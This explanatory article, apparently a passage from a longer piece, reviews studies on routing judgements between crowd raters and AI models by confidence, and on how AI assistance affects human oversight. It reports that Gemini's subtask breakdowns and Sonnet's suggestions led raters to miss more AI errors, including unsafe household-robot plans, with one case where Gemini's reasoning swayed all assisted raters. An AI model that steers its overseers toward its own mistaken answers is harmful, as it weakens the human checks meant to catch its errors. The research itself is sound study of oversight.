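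Shi and colleagues use two quantities to describe the case for combining people and AI. The opportunity is the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong, so choosing the human answer would correct an error. The risk is the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right, so choosing the human answer would introduce an error. These are the figures for Sonnet and people without help; the "both" cells are calculated from the others.

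| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The AI's accuracy is the sum of the first column, 65.3%. Taking away the risk and adding the opportunity gives people's accuracy:

65.3% − 15.5% + 12.7% = 62.5%

A perfect router takes the opportunity and avoids all the risk:

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

People and the AI therefore have similar scores but make many different mistakes. A real router captures only part of the opportunity and takes on some of the risk. If it gives people a share u of the opportunity items and a share v of the risk items, its accuracy in per cent is

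65.3 + 12.7u − 15.5v

Sending a random half of the items to people makes u and v both 0.5 and lowers accuracy to 63.9%. To beat the AI, the router must select opportunity items at more than 1.2 times the rate at which it selects risk items. In the study by Xu and colleagues, where people were much less accurate than the AI, the required ratio was about 3.1. Both ratios are calculated from the published rates.

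The 78% overstates the prospects because the opportunity includes lucky guesses. Tossing a coin on every yes-or-no question would give the right answer on half of the AI's errors. With an AI that is right 65.3% of the time, that would give an "opportunity" of about 17%, which is larger than the one from people here, but no router could use it.

Something similar probably happened with the chatbot replies, which make up a fifth of the items. On the test portion, people matched the reference answer 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing between two replies. A perfect router would still score 70.4% on them.

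Comparing people with a second AI shows more clearly what people add. On the test items, a perfect router between Sonnet and Gemini would reach 74.9% accuracy, while one between people and either model would reach 78% to 79%. People were no more accurate than the second model, but they shared fewer of the first model's mistakes.

The choice of tasks also affects these figures. Shi and colleagues needed tasks with room for improvement, so they kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several others because the AI was already right more than 95% of the time. The 12.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often people could correct an AI in ordinary use.

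### What 260 configurations gained

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a way of measuring the AI's confidence, a way of rescaling it, and a pairing of one model with assisted or unassisted people. For each, they tried several routing rules, such as choosing whichever side was more confident or sending people the items below a confidence threshold. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the AI alone or the people alone, whichever was better.

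This comparison is demanding because the better source is sometimes the people and sometimes the AI, and a developer starting on a new task wouldn't know which. Routing did slightly better than the AI alone. Across all 3,163 test items, adding unassisted people raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0% and Gemini's from 64.9% to 65.7%. These gains were statistically significant but less than a tenth of what a perfect router would add.

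Many of the missed corrections were confident errors. On some unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. Under the rule that compares confidence, these unanimous answers overrode the people's correct answer on 39 tasks. Across the robot and deception datasets, this rule and a router that read the question both missed about 59% of the corrections people could have made. On the other five datasets, both missed only 3% or 4%.

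Shi and colleagues tested the suggestion by Xu and colleagues to route by the type of problem. They turned the earlier study's findings, for example that people are better at spotting social manipulation, into written instructions for another language model, which decided from the question alone who should answer. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be chance. The patterns from the first study apparently did not carry over to the second. Methods that used a smaller model's internal states, or trained a router on past results, did not consistently beat the better source either.

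### A calibrated score that cannot rank cases

Routing requires a model's confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Calibrating the confidence, a common response to bad routing, doesn't guarantee this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same on right and wrong answers. *CALIBER* (2026) also cautions against using calibration error as the only measure.

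Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 cases. The table compares three invented sets of confidence scores for the same answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC, used earlier to rank scans, is here the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
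|---|---|---|
| 70% on every case | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 cases (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 |
| 95% on the 70 right answers, 80% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.275 | 1.00 |

The score in the top row is useless for routing because any threshold sends people either every case or none. The score in the middle row is equally well calibrated but much more useful. Sending people its 50 doubtful cases would catch 25 of the 30 errors, though they would also review 25 answers that were already right. The score in the bottom row is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 90% would catch every error.

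In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, close to the middle row, and Gemini's had 0.68. Rescaling cut the calibration error for all datasets pooled together to between 0.04 and 0.09, but within a single dataset it stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. A model that is overconfident on one kind of task and underconfident on another can look well calibrated when the two are pooled, but someone who uses it for only one of them gets the larger error. The usual rescaling methods also preserve the order of the scores, apart from creating some ties, so they add no information about which answers are wrong.

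*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate the effect of such imprecise ranking. The simulated model is wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5% among the answers it still gives, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If people handled every case it withheld, they would receive about 62% of all cases (calculated from those figures).

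Perfectly ranking the AI's errors would not be enough either, because people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the items. Sending those items to people uses their time without correcting anything.

### Higher average accuracy, fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues revised both kinds of help from the earlier study. In one, Sonnet suggested three answers instead of two, in random order and without confidence figures, so that raters would not simply pick the first. In the other, Gemini again divided the task into parts, but now had to explain how each part related to the overall question so that raters would not lose sight of it. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, and raters could edit them.

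The table shows the raters' majority answers without and then with each kind of help. The figures for items the model got right, and the assisted figures in the last two rows, are calculated from the published rates.

| | Three suggestions from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| On items the model got right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
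| On items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |
| Accuracy of a perfect router | 78% → 72% | 77% → 71% |

The subtasks raised people's accuracy, the usual measure, by two points. But they also lowered the share of the AI's mistakes that people caught from 36% to 22%, and catching those mistakes is their job. Accuracy rose because the model was right on almost two-thirds of the items, so people gained more right answers than they lost by agreeing with it more often. A company that tracked only its raters' accuracy would adopt the tool without noticing that they were catching fewer mistakes.

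The loss matters especially for safety. When detailed plans for a household robot were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggestions and to 84.9% with subtasks, while it rose on safe plans. If developers trained a model on the assisted judgements, they would more often reward unsafe behaviour that the assistant had also missed.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one deception dataset and 16% on the chatbot replies. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its explanations may have persuaded them, or they may have found the same answer attractive for the same reasons. With subtasks, people often had little left to work out. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left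 none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

In one example, a user asks a chatbot whether music can have bad effects, and raters choose between two replies, one of which ends by asking about a film the user had watched. The three unassisted raters preferred that reply, as the original user had. In its subtasks, Gemini noted that the user's message did not mention a film, called the closing question irrelevant and recommended the other reply. All three assisted raters agreed with Gemini. Nobody in the study could see the earlier conversation, in which the film had presumably come up. The subtasks looked like careful reasoning, but every step supported Gemini's conclusion. Given the missing context, the assisted raters' choice may still have been reasonable.

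Routing removed much of the benefit of assistance, but some of the harm remained. A router already uses the AI's answer on most items where the AI is right, so people who agree with the AI on those items add little. On the items the AI got wrong, the combined answer was still 7.2 points less accurate when individual raters had seen three suggestions than when they were unassisted. For subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

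### Limits of the raters and the comparisons

As in the DeepMind experiment, the raters in both studies were crowd workers, not specialists. Xu and colleagues let participants use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so some "unassisted" answers may have had AI help. Shi and colleagues do not know how many of their raters searched the web.

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the differences between conditions may partly reflect who took part. Only 11 people rated the 640 robot tasks without assistance, compared with 21 who saw suggestions and 43 who worked with subtasks. If those 11 were unusually careful, that could account for much of the drop on unsafe plans. Different raters are a less convincing explanation for the overall pattern. A weaker group would probably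 have done worse on all kinds of item, but assisted raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong.

The assistants also worked without web search, although the models they were compared with had it for the factual and cultural questions. Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy on the web-search facts by 26.3 points, but this may be due more to the assistant working from memory than to the effect of suggestions in general. Each kind of help came from only one model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

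Data handling can also distort such comparisons. On the cultural questions, the software initially discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format, but it discarded almost none of the ratings made with subtasks. Shi and colleagues found that this difference explained most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset, and they corrected the error. They have not released the human ratings, which limits independent checks.

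### Why the fact-checking gain did not carry over

People were more accurate than the AI on the cases where it was least confident in the DeepMind experiment, but not, overall, in the study by Xu and colleagues. The table compares majority votes by people who had no help.

| Least confident cases | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 280 sentences | 71.3% | 60.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, all 122 questions | 35.2% | 37.7% |
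| Xu and colleagues, the 20 web-search questions among them | 45% | 30% |

Jain and colleagues had attributed their gain to the AI's fairly well-calibrated confidence and to human accuracy that fell less than the AI's as the AI became less confident. The later results suggest that the second condition matters more. A person can search the web to settle a factual question that confuses an AI, but has no comparable way to settle a hard chemistry problem.

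Factual questions again showed gains in the newer studies. In the study by Xu and colleagues, three of the four extra correct answers were on factual questions. In the study by Shi and colleagues, routing raised Sonnet's accuracy on the web-search facts from 81.2% to 86.2%, even though people alone scored 80.4%. Gemini, which scored 89.2% by itself, gained almost nothing. The DeepMind result therefore looks real but limited to this kind of task, and perhaps to AI raters that still make enough mistakes on it to leave room for improvement.

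A large gap between people and AI explains only some of the weaker results. People trailed the AI by 19 points in the study by Xu and colleagues and by seven in the DeepMind experiment, but by only three in the study by Shi and colleagues, where routing still captured little. Mixing tasks probably made routing harder in that study, because Shi and colleagues fitted each threshold on several datasets together, and low confidence meant different things on different datasets. When Sonnet's five answers disagreed on cultural questions, people were right and Sonnet wrong 33 times, and the reverse happened 17 times. When its answers disagreed on reasoning puzzles, people were right and Sonnet wrong 11 times, and the reverse happened 17 times.

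Choosing the threshold on the test sentences may also have inflated the DeepMind gain. It can't account for the whole difference, because in the study by Xu and colleagues, even a threshold chosen with hindsight would have added only 0.6 points.

Neither of the newer studies tested showing people quotations from sources without the AI's answer, the kind of help that had looked most promising at DeepMind. Shi and colleagues recommend trying this next, along with asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They want both tested on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, because a router based on confidence may never send those to a person.
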